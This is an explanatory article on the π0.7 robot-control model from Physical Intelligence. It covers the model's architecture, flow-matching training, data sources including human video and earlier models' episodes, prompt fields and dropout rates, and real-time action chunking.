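# The training data and prompts of the π0.7 robot model

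## What is π0.7, and how does a model of this kind control a robot?

π0.7 is a neural network that controls robot arms, using camera images and written instructions. The company Physical Intelligence released it on 16 April 2026. Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, founded the company in 2024, according to Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. It builds software meant to run on robots that other companies make.

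Physical Intelligence claimed in its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), that the model makes espresso, folds laundry and builds boxes as well as the separate models it had earlier fine-tuned (trained further) for each of those jobs. The company also reported "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model combines skills it learned separately to do something no training example shows. It compared this to a language model that can translate English into French and write data in JSON, and so can produce a French translation in JSON. Its main examples are an air fryer, which π0.7 loaded although nobody had recorded demonstrations of that task, and a pair of industrial arms that folded laundry although the company had no laundry recordings from those arms. In the accompanying technical paper, also titled *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) credit these abilities to varied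 training data combined with unusually detailed prompts, which tell the model both what to do and how to do it.

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and text and outputs robot movements. The approach became prominent with RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. As Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, recounts, Google trained a language model that could also handle images to generate robot actions directly.

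Because robot data is scarce, developers take a network already trained on web text and images and train it further on robot data. Physical Intelligence pointed out in *π0* (2024), the announcement of its first model, that the web holds enormous amounts of text and pictures but no comparable store of robot recordings. Some early evidence supports this approach. On a shirt-folding test, π0 scored 1.0, while a smaller version without the web training scored 0.5; on an easy table-clearing test, the scores were 0.971 and 0.443. But the smaller version had only 470 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), against more than 3 billion for π0, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from web training and how much from size.

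### Learning from recorded episodes

The basic unit of robot data is the episode. An episode is a recording of one attempt at a task, with the images, the robot's joint positions and the actions at every time step. People usually record episodes by teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot's arms to do the task while a computer stores the data.

Imitation learning trains a model on these recordings. For a given moment in an episode, the training program gives the network the images and joint positions up to that moment, along with a text such as "clean up the kitchen". The network predicts the next movements. The program compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the network to make the recorded movements more probable. After enough examples, the network can produce roughly the movements a demonstrator would have made, even in a situation that matches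 no recording exactly.

This procedure doesn't distinguish good movements from bad ones, so if the teleoperator fumbled a grasp, the model is trained to reproduce the fumble. To avoid this, developers have often kept only clean demonstrations that follow a consistent strategy. Ai and colleagues object that such filtering is laborious, has to be redone for each task and discards useful information. They also trained π0.7 on clumsy and failed episodes, including many in which an earlier model had controlled the robot, and added human video and web data.

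### One control cycle

Suppose a two-armed robot at a kitchen counter is told to peel vegetables. The model receives images from up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and, on mobile robots, one facing backward. Each camera can also supply up to six history frames, spaced a second apart, which show what has just happened. A vision encoder converts the images into tokens, the numerical units that the rest of the network processes, and compresses the history so that it takes up no more tokens than a single image. The model also receives the robot's joint positions and the prompt.

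All of this enters the backbone, the large pretrained network that handles images and text. A smaller network, the action expert, takes the backbone's internal activations as input and predicts an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions, all at once. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps per second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The UR5e, a heavier industrial arm the team used for some tests, runs at 20 steps per second, so a chunk covers two and a half seconds.

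The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 steps of a chunk before switching to a new one computed from newer images. At 50 steps per second, it gets a new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, which is often enough to react when the peeler slips and avoids running a very large network for every step. A simple controller on each robot drives the motors toward the positions in the chunk. If the chunk contains gripper positions rather than joint angles, a geometric calculation first converts them to joint angles.

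The arms keep moving while the model computes, so the images behind each new chunk are out of date by the time it is ready. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, Ai and colleagues generated a chunk in 38 milliseconds using the leanest version of the model with three cameras. Adding image history and pictures of the desired result to the input raised the time to as much as 127 milliseconds. At 50 steps per second, the robot moves more than six steps in that time, and switching straight to the new chunk could jerk the arm. To prevent this, π0.7 uses a technique called real-time action chunking, in which the model also receives the actions the robot is already committed to and generates a chunk that continues them smoothly. During training, the team simulated delays of 0 to 12 steps, or up to 240 milliseconds at 50 steps per second, which leaves some margin over the slowest case they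 measured.

### Flow matching

The action expert outputs continuous movements. The obvious way to train it, penalizing the squared distance between a single predicted movement and the recorded one, would fail when people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a mug to the left and half to the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight through the middle, and the arm hits the mug.

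Flow matching, which Physical Intelligence describes as a variant of the diffusion methods used in image generators, gets around the problem by starting from noise. In training, the program takes a recorded action chunk and blends it with random numbers in some random proportion. The action expert learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded chunk. In the common straight-line version of the method, with $a$ for the recorded chunk, $\varepsilon$ for the noise and $\tau$ for a number between 0 and 1, the blend is

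$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

and the network learns to predict $a - \varepsilon$ when given $x_\tau$, $\tau$, the observations and the prompt. When the robot is running there is no recorded chunk to aim at. The action expert starts from pure noise, predicts a direction, moves a little way along it and predicts again from the new position. π0.7 takes five of these steps to arrive at a finished chunk.

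A simple example shows why the model produces one of the demonstrated actions rather than their average. The action is one number, and demonstrators choose −1 (left) half the time and +1 (right) the other half. The guess that minimizes squared error is 0, which no demonstrator chose. With an ideally trained flow, every starting value above zero ends at +1 and every starting value below zero ends at −1. The predicted direction is at first an average over both options. Once the point lies slightly to one side, recordings on that side are more likely to be the source of the blend, so the prediction shifts toward them. Repeated runs therefore go left about half the time and right the other half.

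A model that keeps the options apart can still pick a bad one. If a third of the recorded grasps are clumsy, a model that reproduces its data faithfully will grasp clumsily about a third of the time. Ai and colleagues describe a slightly different danger of mixed data, which is that a model averages the different behaviours and does none of them well. Their remedy, a more specific prompt, addresses both problems because fewer recorded behaviours fit it.

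### The training objective

Ai and colleagues write the goal of training as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, \mathcal{C}_t)\big]$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the log-probability of the recorded action chunk, given the recent observations and the prompt, averaged over the training data. The symbols are defined below.

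- $\theta$ is the full set of the network's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with those parameters. Robotics researchers call such a model a policy, a rule for choosing actions.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the training dataset, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over examples drawn from it.
- $a_{t:t+H}$ is the action chunk that starts at time step $t$. $H$ is its length, 50 steps in π0.7.
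- $o_{t-T:t}$ stands for the observations over a recent window of length $T$. A single observation $o_t$ consists of the images from the $n$ cameras, $I_t^1$ to $I_t^n$, and the joint positions $q_t$.
- $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the prompt, which the paper also calls the context. In a conventional VLA it contains only a language instruction, $\ell_t$.

The logarithm heavily penalizes the model for giving a recorded chunk almost no probability, so the model has to assign some probability even to rare behaviour in the data. According to the paper, flow matching optimizes an approximate lower bound on this log-probability rather than computing it exactly.

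The formula is ordinary. It has no term for success or reward, so a failed episode counts as much as a perfect one. Ai and colleagues instead changed the data and the prompts. They filled the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with data that other developers would often throw out, and they put enough information into the prompt $\mathcal{C}_t$ to explain the differences between episodes. If the prompt marks an episode as poor, the model learns what poor episodes look like under that label, and an operator can then ask for good ones.

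### Inside the network

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Roughly 4 billion belong to the backbone, which starts out as Gemma3, a vision-language model from Google, and includes a vision encoder of 400 million. The action expert has 860 million. That total leaves out two helper models that can run alongside: a high-level policy, which chooses the next step and puts it into words, and an image generator, which draws how the scene should look after that step. The image generator began as a 14-billion-parameter model, so it is larger than π0.7 itself.

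During training, the backbone learns to predict the same actions as the action expert, but as discrete tokens, much as a language model predicts words. It receives no gradients (signals computed from the prediction error that show how to change each parameter) from the action expert. This arrangement makes the backbone's training steadier and helps it keep what it learned from the web.

### From π0 to π0.7

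Most of this design is older than π0.7. The first model, π0, was released on 31 October 2024. It combined a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with an action expert and could issue up to 50 motor commands per second. It was trained on open datasets and Physical Intelligence's own recordings on eight kinds of robot. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and, according to the company's website, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms that were entirely new to it. π0.5 also used short intermediate instructions such as "open the fridge door", which π0.7 kept.

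π0.6 came later in 2025, and in November of that year the company presented π*0.6, a version that improves through reinforcement learning, or practice with feedback on the outcome. The last building block was MEM (Multi-Scale Embodied Memory), published on 3 March 2026, which gives the models a memory of recent and of more distant events for tasks that last longer than ten minutes. π0.7 builds on the architecture of π0.6 and uses MEM's method of compressing past images.

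According to Ai and colleagues, π0, π0.5 and π0.6 all received a short text description of the task as their context. For π0.7 the team added more expressive language, labels describing how an episode went, and pictures of the desired near-future scene. They write that they "do not aim to propose a new architecture or model design", and present the work as a method for training VLAs on more varied data, with experiments on what it achieves. This description is mostly fair, although the input for pictures of the desired scene is new relative to π0.6 with MEM, and they list it as an architectural component. Other research groups had already steered robots with goal images, and others had trained on human video and on robots' autonomous experience.

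π0.7 differs from π0.5 and π0.6 in its data, memory and prompts, so outperforming the older models does not show which change was responsible. The experiments that help identify the cause are those in which the team trained π0.7 again with one ingredient left out.

### Availability

Outsiders can run π0, the oldest of these models, because the company released its code and weights (the trained parameters) in February 2025. π0.5 is partly open. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the documentation for a widely used open-source version, notes that the original release left out components such as subtask prediction. The company lists no comparable release for π0.7, so nearly everything known about the model's performance comes from the company's own tests on its own robots.

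On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a paid API for its newer models, which lets other companies' software use them over the internet. According to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), developers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune a model on computers the company manages, and run the result from the cloud. Access is through a waitlist. An entrepreneur interviewed for 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese article of 24 October on the launch, said the company had not announced prices.

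It is unclear whether the API runs π0.7. The company offers "our latest models" and invites developers to fine-tune "a π model", without giving a version number, and says it can replace the underlying models rapidly. Dina, writing two weeks after the launch, does not identify the model either. Even if it is π0.7, customers' results would be a different kind of evidence, because the main claims for π0.7 concern what it can do without fine-tuning. Almond, a San Francisco robot maker, had its two-armed robot deburring spacers after four days of work with the API, but it used a model fine-tuned for that task.

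## What data was π0.7 trained on?

π0.7's training data includes robot episodes, video of people working with their hands, and images, video and text from the web. Ai and colleagues describe it in two paragraphs, without quantities. They list demonstrations, autonomous episodes from model evaluations, human interventions during autonomous runs, open-source robot datasets, first-person human video, web data and video captioning.

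These sources can train different parts of the model. Robot episodes contain actions, so they can train the action expert. Captioned photos have no actions and can only train the backbone to produce text. Human video falls between these because it shows movements but doesn't record them as commands a robot could execute.

### Demonstrations

A training example from a demonstration pairs one moment of an episode and its prompt with the action chunk that followed. The team recorded demonstrations on static and mobile robots with one or two arms, in lab-like and home-like rooms at the company and in real homes. A large fraction of the data came from arms like those of the company's lightweight static two-armed robot. The two-armed UR5e is among the robots with the least data, according to the announcement by Ai and colleagues.

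Robots with different bodies need different numbers of commands, so for π0, Physical Intelligence gave every robot an action list of 18 numbers, enough for the robot that needs the most. A single UR5e arm with a gripper uses seven of them, and the training program fills the other 11 with zeros.

The best evidence that varied demonstrations help comes from *π0.5*, in which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tried to get mobile robots to tidy homes they had never been in. They had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, and added recordings from static arms, which were lighter and easier to carry into more homes, and lab recordings from many kinds of robot. Leaving out either the static-arm or the lab recordings significantly lowered performance on four household tasks in mock homes, and leaving out both lowered it further. Each model made 10 attempts at each task.

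Another experiment varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104, with each model trained on the same number of distinct samples. Performance generally rose with the number of homes, and the model trained on 104 homes did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. This result depended on including the other data sources. Models trained on mobile-robot data alone did significantly worse, even when that data came from the test homes.

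### Episodes from earlier models

π0.7's training data includes many episodes that earlier versions of the company's models produced during evaluation, as well as runs by π\*0.6 during its reinforcement learning. These episodes have the same format as demonstrations, except that a model chose the actions. Labels in the prompt mark how well each episode went.

Some of these episodes come from specialist models that had practised one job until they were fast and reliable. π0.7 can learn their skills by imitating them, which is called distillation. Autonomous episodes also show situations that human demonstrators rarely get into. As Physical Intelligence explained when it presented π\*0.6, a model trained by imitation makes small mistakes, such as missing a grasp. Each mistake leaves the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger one.

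The team also trained a version of π0.7 without any autonomous evaluation episodes. It did worse than the full model at making espresso, building boxes and folding two kinds of laundry, and the gap was clearest in throughput, the number of successes per hour. So the episodes help, but the experiment doesn't show whether π0.7 benefits more from the specialists' skill or from the wider range of situations.

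In an intervention, a person takes over the controls during an autonomous run. *π*0.6* (2025), the paper on the reinforcement-learning model, describes training on such corrections by expert operators. If a robot folding a shirt picks up two layers of cloth instead of one, a recording of the intervention shows the operator releasing the extra layer and carrying on, whereas a failed autonomous run might show only the mistake. Ai and colleagues list interventions among π0.7's training data but give no further details.

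### Open-source robot datasets

The π0.7 paper lists open-source robot datasets among the training data but does not name them. The company's announcement mentions one, DROID, because the team found recordings in it that were relevant to the air fryer test. π0 also used DROID, along with Bridge v2 and part of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of data from 22 robots. π0.5 used Open X-Embodiment too.

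The robots in these datasets typically have one or two cameras and receive 2 to 10 commands per second, according to Physical Intelligence, while most of the company's own robots receive 50. The recordings cover a wide range of objects and places but are a poor source of fast, precise movements, for which the company relied on its own recordings.

Physical Intelligence may also have trained π0.7 on data from its partners. It included recordings from Weave, a partner in laundry folding, when it trained a variant of π0.6. The π0.7 paper doesn't list partner data as a separate source, so it is unclear whether π0.7 used any.

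### Web data and captions

Examples from the web train the model to answer in text. In visual question answering, the model learns to answer questions about pictures. In object localization, it might receive a photo of a kitchen and the word "kettle" and learn to give the kettle's position. Ai and colleagues also list attribute prediction (naming properties of objects) and text-only examples.

π0.7 learns video captioning on clips from the web and the company's own robots. The same robot recording can therefore train the model both to act and to describe what is happening.

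When Black and colleagues removed web data from π0.5's training, its performance on the four household tasks showed no statistically significant change, but it became significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of objects that its robot data didn't cover. They suspect that web data gives the model broad knowledge of what objects are called and look like. That fits the results, since a web photo of a colander can help a robot recognize one but doesn't show it how to move.

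### Why human video is hard to use

Video of people is easier to collect than robot data because a person can wear a camera while working. However, the video contains no robot commands. Footage of someone folding a towel shows where the hands went, but not the joint angles or gripper positions that would make a robot do the same.

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) also notes that people and robots look and move differently, so a model may fail to connect a hand closing on a cup with a gripper doing the same. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by masking parts of the image, using image generators to turn human hands into robot hands, or building robots that move more like people. The company says these methods can work but considers them less general.

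*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) took a simpler approach and treated the person as one more kind of robot. Demonstrators wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the movement of the head camera and the positions of 17 points on each hand. The team used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate a position and orientation for the hand, comparable to those of a robot's gripper.

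An action was then the movement of each hand relative to its current pose, described by six numbers per hand. Another six numbers described the head camera's movement, which stood in for the movement of a mobile robot's base. The team did not estimate how far each hand was open, which is difficult while the hand is holding something, so the model had to learn when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

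The hand tracking was imprecise. In the later conference version of the paper, Kareer and colleagues report an average error of about 25 millimetres per point on a public dataset, close to the 22.5 millimetres for a recent open-source method. The error fell to about 6 millimetres after they corrected for overall shifts, rotation and scale. Using movements relative to the current pose should remove some of the same error, because a constant shift in position cancels out.

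### What the model learned from human video

Kareer and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on half human video and half robot data from the most similar task. They recorded three hours of video for each of three tasks and five hours for a fourth. In each test, one element appeared in the human video but not in the robot data. The table shows the results with and without the video, and how often the robot failed by choosing the wrong step or the wrong place for an object.

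| Task | Only in the human video | Score without video | Score with video | Wrong step or place, without → with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% | 39% → 6% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% | 62% → 23% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% | 39% → 13% |
| Sort eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% | 52% → 50% |

The scores for the spice rack and dresser are success rates. The table score is based on how many objects the robot put in the right container, and the egg score is sorting accuracy. The company said performance roughly doubled, which fits the spice rack and dresser, but the table score rose by about a fifth.

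The team ran only 20 to 40 trials per experiment. With so few trials, the gain is about three standard errors on the spice rack and about two on the dresser, so a repeat could give quite different results, especially for the dresser.

The failures suggest that human video mostly taught the model what to do, and less often how to do it. Wrong choices became much rarer on three of the four tasks, while fumbled grasps and placements remained common. On the dresser task, fumbles rose from 12% to 26%, perhaps because a robot that starts with the right step gets far enough to fumble. The exception was the egg task, where fumbles fell from 43% to 15%. In a fifth task, which appears only in the conference version, the robot had to sort tools into a toolbox and latch the lids. The robot data for this task contained the individual movements, but only the human video showed them combined this way. Adding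 the video raised the score by 59 percentage points.

Human video was nearly as useful as a comparable amount of data from the target robot for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser. It was much less useful for clearing the table, where the score was 25% with human video and 65% with data from the target robot. However, the same paper also reports a score of 63% for the table task with human video. It describes the 25% as the result of "human data alone", which may mean a different training mixture, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

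### Why the earlier robot training mattered

Kareer and colleagues' main finding concerns how the model was trained before it saw any human video. They prepared versions of the model with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task from the robots used in the tests, and one more version that also had data from other robots. They then fine-tuned each version twice, once with human video and once without.

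Versions of the model with no robot training, or only a quarter of it, gained nothing from the human video. Versions with three-quarters or more gained substantially, and data from other robots increased the gains further. On the egg task, for example, the score of the model trained with human video kept rising as robot training increased. Without the video, more robot training soon stopped helping, because none of the robot data showed eggs sorted by colour.

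Kareer and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for human and robot examples. When the model had trained on little robot data, the two sets formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional plot, and they overlapped more as the robot data increased. They interpret this as a sign that the model had learned similar representations of a human hand and a robot gripper doing the same job. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The experiment also changed the quantity and variety of robot data together, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

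### Human video in π0.7

Ai and colleagues list first-person human video among π0.7's training data and cite the transfer study as related work, but they don't say whether π0.7 learned from the video in the same way. They do not explain whether they tracked people's hands, how they obtained actions from the video or how much of it they used. They also did not train a version of π0.7 without it, so the video's contribution is unknown.

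Kareer and colleagues added a few hours of human video, recorded for the specific task, to a model that had already finished its general training. They left using human video during general training to future work. By contrast, π0.7's broad training mixture includes human video, and the team tested the model without fine-tuning it for individual tasks.

Ai and colleagues do describe one use of human video in some detail. They trained the separate image generator partly on it. The generator doesn't need the commands missing from the video, because it only has to predict a picture. π0.7 can then use knowledge from the video through the pictures it receives.

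### Cutting episodes into segments

A robot episode can last several minutes, and a label such as "clean the kitchen" gives little detail about what the robot is doing at any moment. Annotators therefore divide episodes into segments and describe each one in text, for example "open the fridge door". In π0's data, a segment typically lasted about two seconds. For π0.5, Black and colleagues had people annotate all robot data for multi-step tasks. The π0.7 paper mentions detailed descriptions of segments but gives no typical segment length.

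An annotated segment can teach a model both to choose the next step and to carry it out. Black and colleagues express this as

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the overall task and $\hat{\ell}$ is the text for the next step. The last factor is the probability of choosing that step, given the scene and the task. The factor before it is the probability of a sequence of movements, given the scene and the step. In π0.5 the same network did both jobs. With π0.7, a separate high-level policy or a person supplies the step.

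The boundaries between segments have to be accurate because they determine which description each movement is paired with. If an annotator ends "open the fridge door" half a second late, when the gripper is already moving toward the milk, 25 steps of reaching for the milk are labeled as opening the door (at 50 steps per second). That is a quarter of a two-second segment.

The damage could be worse for the image generator, because it learns to predict the last frame of each segment. With the late boundary, it would learn that opening a fridge door ends with a gripper near the milk. Ai and colleagues found that the quality of the labels, especially the timing of the boundaries, strongly affected the quality of the generated pictures. They trained the generator only on the best-annotated part of their data.

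### Evaluation episodes the team left out

If an earlier model had attempted the air fryer task in an evaluation and π0.7 had been trained on the recording, the task would no longer have been new to π0.7. In a footnote, Ai and colleagues state that they excluded autonomous data from any "generalization-focused evaluation task", including those in the paper.

If the team applied this rule consistently, π0.7 did not learn the unfamiliar tasks from earlier models' attempts at the same tests. But the rule covers only autonomous data, so demonstrations, open-source datasets, human video and web data could still contain similar behaviour. Autonomous episodes from other evaluations could too. The footnote also doesn't mention human interventions during the excluded tests, although keeping those and discarding the rest of the run would be odd.

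The exclusion does not apply to tests of speed and reliability on familiar tasks. For the espresso, laundry and box tasks, the team deliberately trained π0.7 on episodes from specialist models, then compared it with those same models. This is reasonable for testing whether one model can match several specialists, but π0.7 did not reach their level independently.

### What the company has not disclosed

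The π0.7 paper does not give the total hours of data, the share from each source, or the sampling weights, which determine how often training draws on each part of the data. Physical Intelligence gave more detail about its earlier models. For π0, it reported about 10,000 hours of robot data. The company's own recordings contained 903 million time steps, 88% of them from two-armed robots, and covered 68 broadly defined tasks on seven robot set-ups. Open-source datasets made up 9.1% of the training mixture.

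It also published its weighting rule, which gave a combination of task and robot with $n$ samples a weight of $n^{0.43}$. A combination with 100 times as much data as another received only about seven times the weight. This kept large collections, such as laundry folding, from dominating. Because of weighting like this, readers can infer little about what a model mostly trained on from a list of its data sources. Even the number of hours from each source would not show how often each recording was used.

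For π0.5, Black and colleagues reported that 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. They named the main web datasets, including COCO for captions and VQAv2 for questions about images. For the second phase, they kept only successful robot episodes below a certain length. The training data for π0.7, by contrast, includes failures and slow attempts, but the π0.7 paper doesn't say how many.

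Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much more data π0.7 had than π0.6, or whether it was trained on a few hours of human video or thousands. One experiment shows that the make-up of the data matters. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The version without the varied data did significantly worse on short, unfamiliar tasks, although both were trained on the same amount of robot data. The researchers do not say how they measured variety or what the more varied 20% contained.

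## What can a prompt to π0.7 contain?

A prompt to π0.7 can combine text, labels and pictures. Ai and colleagues give an example for a robot that is about to peel vegetables. The example starts with the current camera images, which count as observations, followed by the parts in this table.

| Part | Sample value | What it specifies | Who supplies it when the robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal images | Up to three pictures | How the scene should look shortly | A separate image generator, if used |
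| Task | peel vegetables | The whole job | The user |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | The current step | The high-level policy or a person |
| Speed | 8000 | The length of the whole episode, in time steps | The operator, before the start |
| Quality | 5 | How well the whole episode went, from 1 to 5 | The operator, before the start |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot makes a mistake in the current segment | The operator, before the start |
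| Control mode | joint | What the numbers in the action chunk mean | The operator, before the start |

### What each part adds

The task text "peel vegetables" gives the goal but not the next step. A robot with empty grippers could reach for the peeler, a carrot or the bowl, and the subtask instruction specifies which. The task text is still useful because the same step can belong to different jobs. For example, a robot picking up the peeler has to hold it by the handle if it is about to peel a carrot, but could hold it anywhere if it is clearing the counter.

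A text instruction leaves out details that affect the movement. For example, Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A subgoal image can show the gripper in the right place. The model accepts one subgoal image for the front camera and one for each wrist camera.

The next three fields, the episode metadata, describe how an episode went. They can distinguish a recording in which the operator worked quickly from one in which the operator fumbled, even if both show the same task and step and end with the same scene. The speed field gives the episode's length in timesteps, so a higher number means a slower episode. The sample's 8,000 timesteps last 160 seconds on a robot that runs at 50 per second, but would last 400 seconds on the UR5e, which runs at 20. The number covers the entire peeling job, not just the current step of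 picking up the peeler.

No field in the sample identifies the robot or gives its control rate, so the model has to infer which arms it is controlling from the camera images and joint positions.

### Control mode

In "joint" control mode, each action gives target angles for the arm's joints. In "ee" (end-effector) mode, it gives a target position and orientation for the gripper. The same movement produces different numbers in the two modes, so the prompt has to specify which kind the model should output. That is probably why the team never removed this field during training, although the paper doesn't give a reason.

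In an appendix, Ai and colleagues compared joint control with gripper-position control on six tasks that they used to test transfer between robots, from setting a table to folding a shirt. They found no substantial difference, even though arms of different lengths need different joint angles to bring their grippers to the same corner of a shirt. They therefore used joint control in the main transfer tests. The comparison used π0.5 and π0.6, and they report no equivalent test of π0.7.

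### Prompt dropout

Users can leave out parts of a prompt because π0.7 has trained on many incomplete prompts. During training, the program that prepares the examples randomly removes parts of the prompt, a technique called prompt dropout. If every training example had a quality score, a prompt without one would be unlike any the model had trained on, and the model's output could be unreliable.

Ai and colleagues give these rates:

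- Subgoal images appear in 25% of the examples in each training batch.
- In examples with subgoal images, the program drops the subtask instruction 30% of the time.
- It drops all the metadata 15% of the time, and each of the three labels individually with a probability of 5%.
- It never drops the control mode.

The program also drops the history frames 30% of the time and, on robots with a rear camera, the rear view 30% of the time.

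If the program makes each of these choices independently and applies the 5% rate when it has kept the metadata as a whole, the rates produce the following mix.

| What the example includes | Calculation | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| All three metadata labels | 0.85 × 0.95³ | 73% |
| One or two metadata labels | 0.85 × (1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³) | 12% |
| No metadata labels | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05³ | 15% |
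| Subgoal images and a subtask instruction | 0.25 × 0.70 | 17.5% |
| Subgoal images but no subtask instruction | 0.25 × 0.30 | 7.5% |
| Subgoal images, a subtask instruction and all three labels | 0.175 × 0.73 | 13% |

A prompt as complete as the sample is therefore fairly rare in training. The 7.5% of examples with subgoal images but no subtask instruction prepare the model for similar prompts in practice. When the two-armed UR5e folded a shirt, its prompt contained subgoal images and metadata but no subtask instruction.

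Ai and colleagues limited subgoal images to a quarter of the examples because the model trained significantly faster with them. A subgoal image shows the near future, so the model only has to work out which movement leads there from the current scene. If every example included one, the model might learn little from the text.

Leaving out a label has a cost. When the quality score $m$ is missing, an ideally trained model mixes the behaviours it would produce for each possible score:

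$$\pi(a \mid o, \mathcal{C}_{-m}) = \sum_m p(m \mid o, \mathcal{C}_{-m})\;\pi(a \mid o, \mathcal{C}_{-m}, m)$$

Here $o$ stands for the observations, $a$ for the action chunk and $\mathcal{C}_{-m}$ for the rest of the prompt. The weight $p$ is the share of matching training examples that have score $m$. If 30% of those examples have a score of 2 and the rest a score of 5, a model prompted without a score produces the poorer behaviour about 30% of the time. Ai and colleagues always supplied the metadata and the control mode in their tests.

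The published rates don't account for a common kind of prompt, one that gives only a general instruction. The paper gives a rate for dropping the subtask instruction when subgoal images are present, but no rate for dropping it when they are absent, or for dropping the overall task. Yet it says users can omit the subtask instruction, and the team had π0.7 replace a trash bag after a general instruction like "take out the trash". Some training examples presumably had only a general instruction, perhaps because nobody had divided those episodes into segments, but the paper doesn't say how many.

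### The loop at run time

Ai and colleagues give the procedure for running the robot in Algorithm 1. The user supplies the task. The operator chooses the control mode and the metadata, normally asking for a fast, mistake-free episode of the highest quality, and these settings stay fixed. The high-level policy or a person gives the first subtask instruction. The image generator, which the paper calls a world model, then produces the first subgoal images from the camera images, the subtask instruction and the metadata. These images complete the prompt, and π0.7 generates its first action chunk.

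The program then repeats three operations at every time step:

1. If the subtask instruction has changed, or four seconds have passed since the last subgoal images, it requests new ones from the world model.
2. If 15 or 25 steps have passed since it last requested an action chunk, it requests another from π0.7. The input includes the newest camera images, the prompt and the actions still left in the current chunk.
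3. It sends the next action to the robot.

The high-level policy and the world model run in parallel with π0.7, which uses the latest text and images available, so the robot doesn't have to wait for new ones. This matters most for the world model, which needs 1.25 seconds to generate a set of subgoal images, even on four H100 processors. That is about ten times as long as π0.7 takes to generate its slowest action chunk.

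Suppose the robot runs at 50 steps per second and the program requests a new chunk every 25 steps. Three seconds into the job, the subtask instruction changes from "pick up the peeler" to "pick up the carrot". The world model starts generating new pictures immediately and finishes at 4.25 seconds. The chunks requested at 3, 3.5 and 4 seconds therefore still use the old pictures, in which the gripper holds the peeler. The request at 4.5 seconds is the first to include the new ones. If the instruction then stays the same, the world model starts generating another set at 8.25 seconds.

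The text and the subgoal images may therefore correspond to different steps for more than a second. Ai and colleagues call their approach "naive" and don't report how often this mismatch causes errors. Running the model without subgoal images avoids it.

Algorithm 1 can also optionally use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the metadata by comparing predictions made with and without it. This guidance depends on prompt dropout, since the model must handle both kinds of prompt.

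### Real-time action chunking

π0 and π0.5 did not normally move while computing. As Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains, the robot finished one chunk, waited for the model and started the next chunk from rest. The pauses slowed it down. They also changed how it moved in a way that the training data didn't cover, because human demonstrators don't stop between chunks.

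The program can avoid the pauses by requesting the next chunk early, but the new chunk may follow a different plan. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm approaching an obstacle. The current chunk takes the arm over the obstacle, but the next chunk, which arrives seven steps after the program requested it, takes the arm underneath. A sudden switch would require a violent acceleration, and averaging the two paths could send the arm into the obstacle.

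Real-time chunking handles the delay while the model computes a new chunk of actions. If that takes six steps, the new chunk must start with the next six actions from the old one, and the model fills in the rest, like the missing part of a photograph. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips those six actions because it has already performed them.

The original version enforced this at run time by correcting the model's output at every flow-matching step, which added to the delay. π0.7 uses a later version from Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, which moves the extra work into training. For each recorded chunk, the training program picks a random delay of $d$ steps. It leaves the first $d$ actions intact and blends only the later ones with noise. In the flow-matching formula from earlier, $x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$,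 this amounts to setting $\tau = 1$ for the first $d$ actions, so that $x_\tau = a$. The program measures the prediction error only on the remaining actions. The model thus learns the distribution

$$p(a_{t+d:t+H} \mid o_t, a_{t:t+d})$$

for the rest of the chunk, given the observations and the first $d$ actions. (The formula leaves out the prompt.) When the robot is running, the program fills in those first actions from the old chunk, which requires no extra computation.

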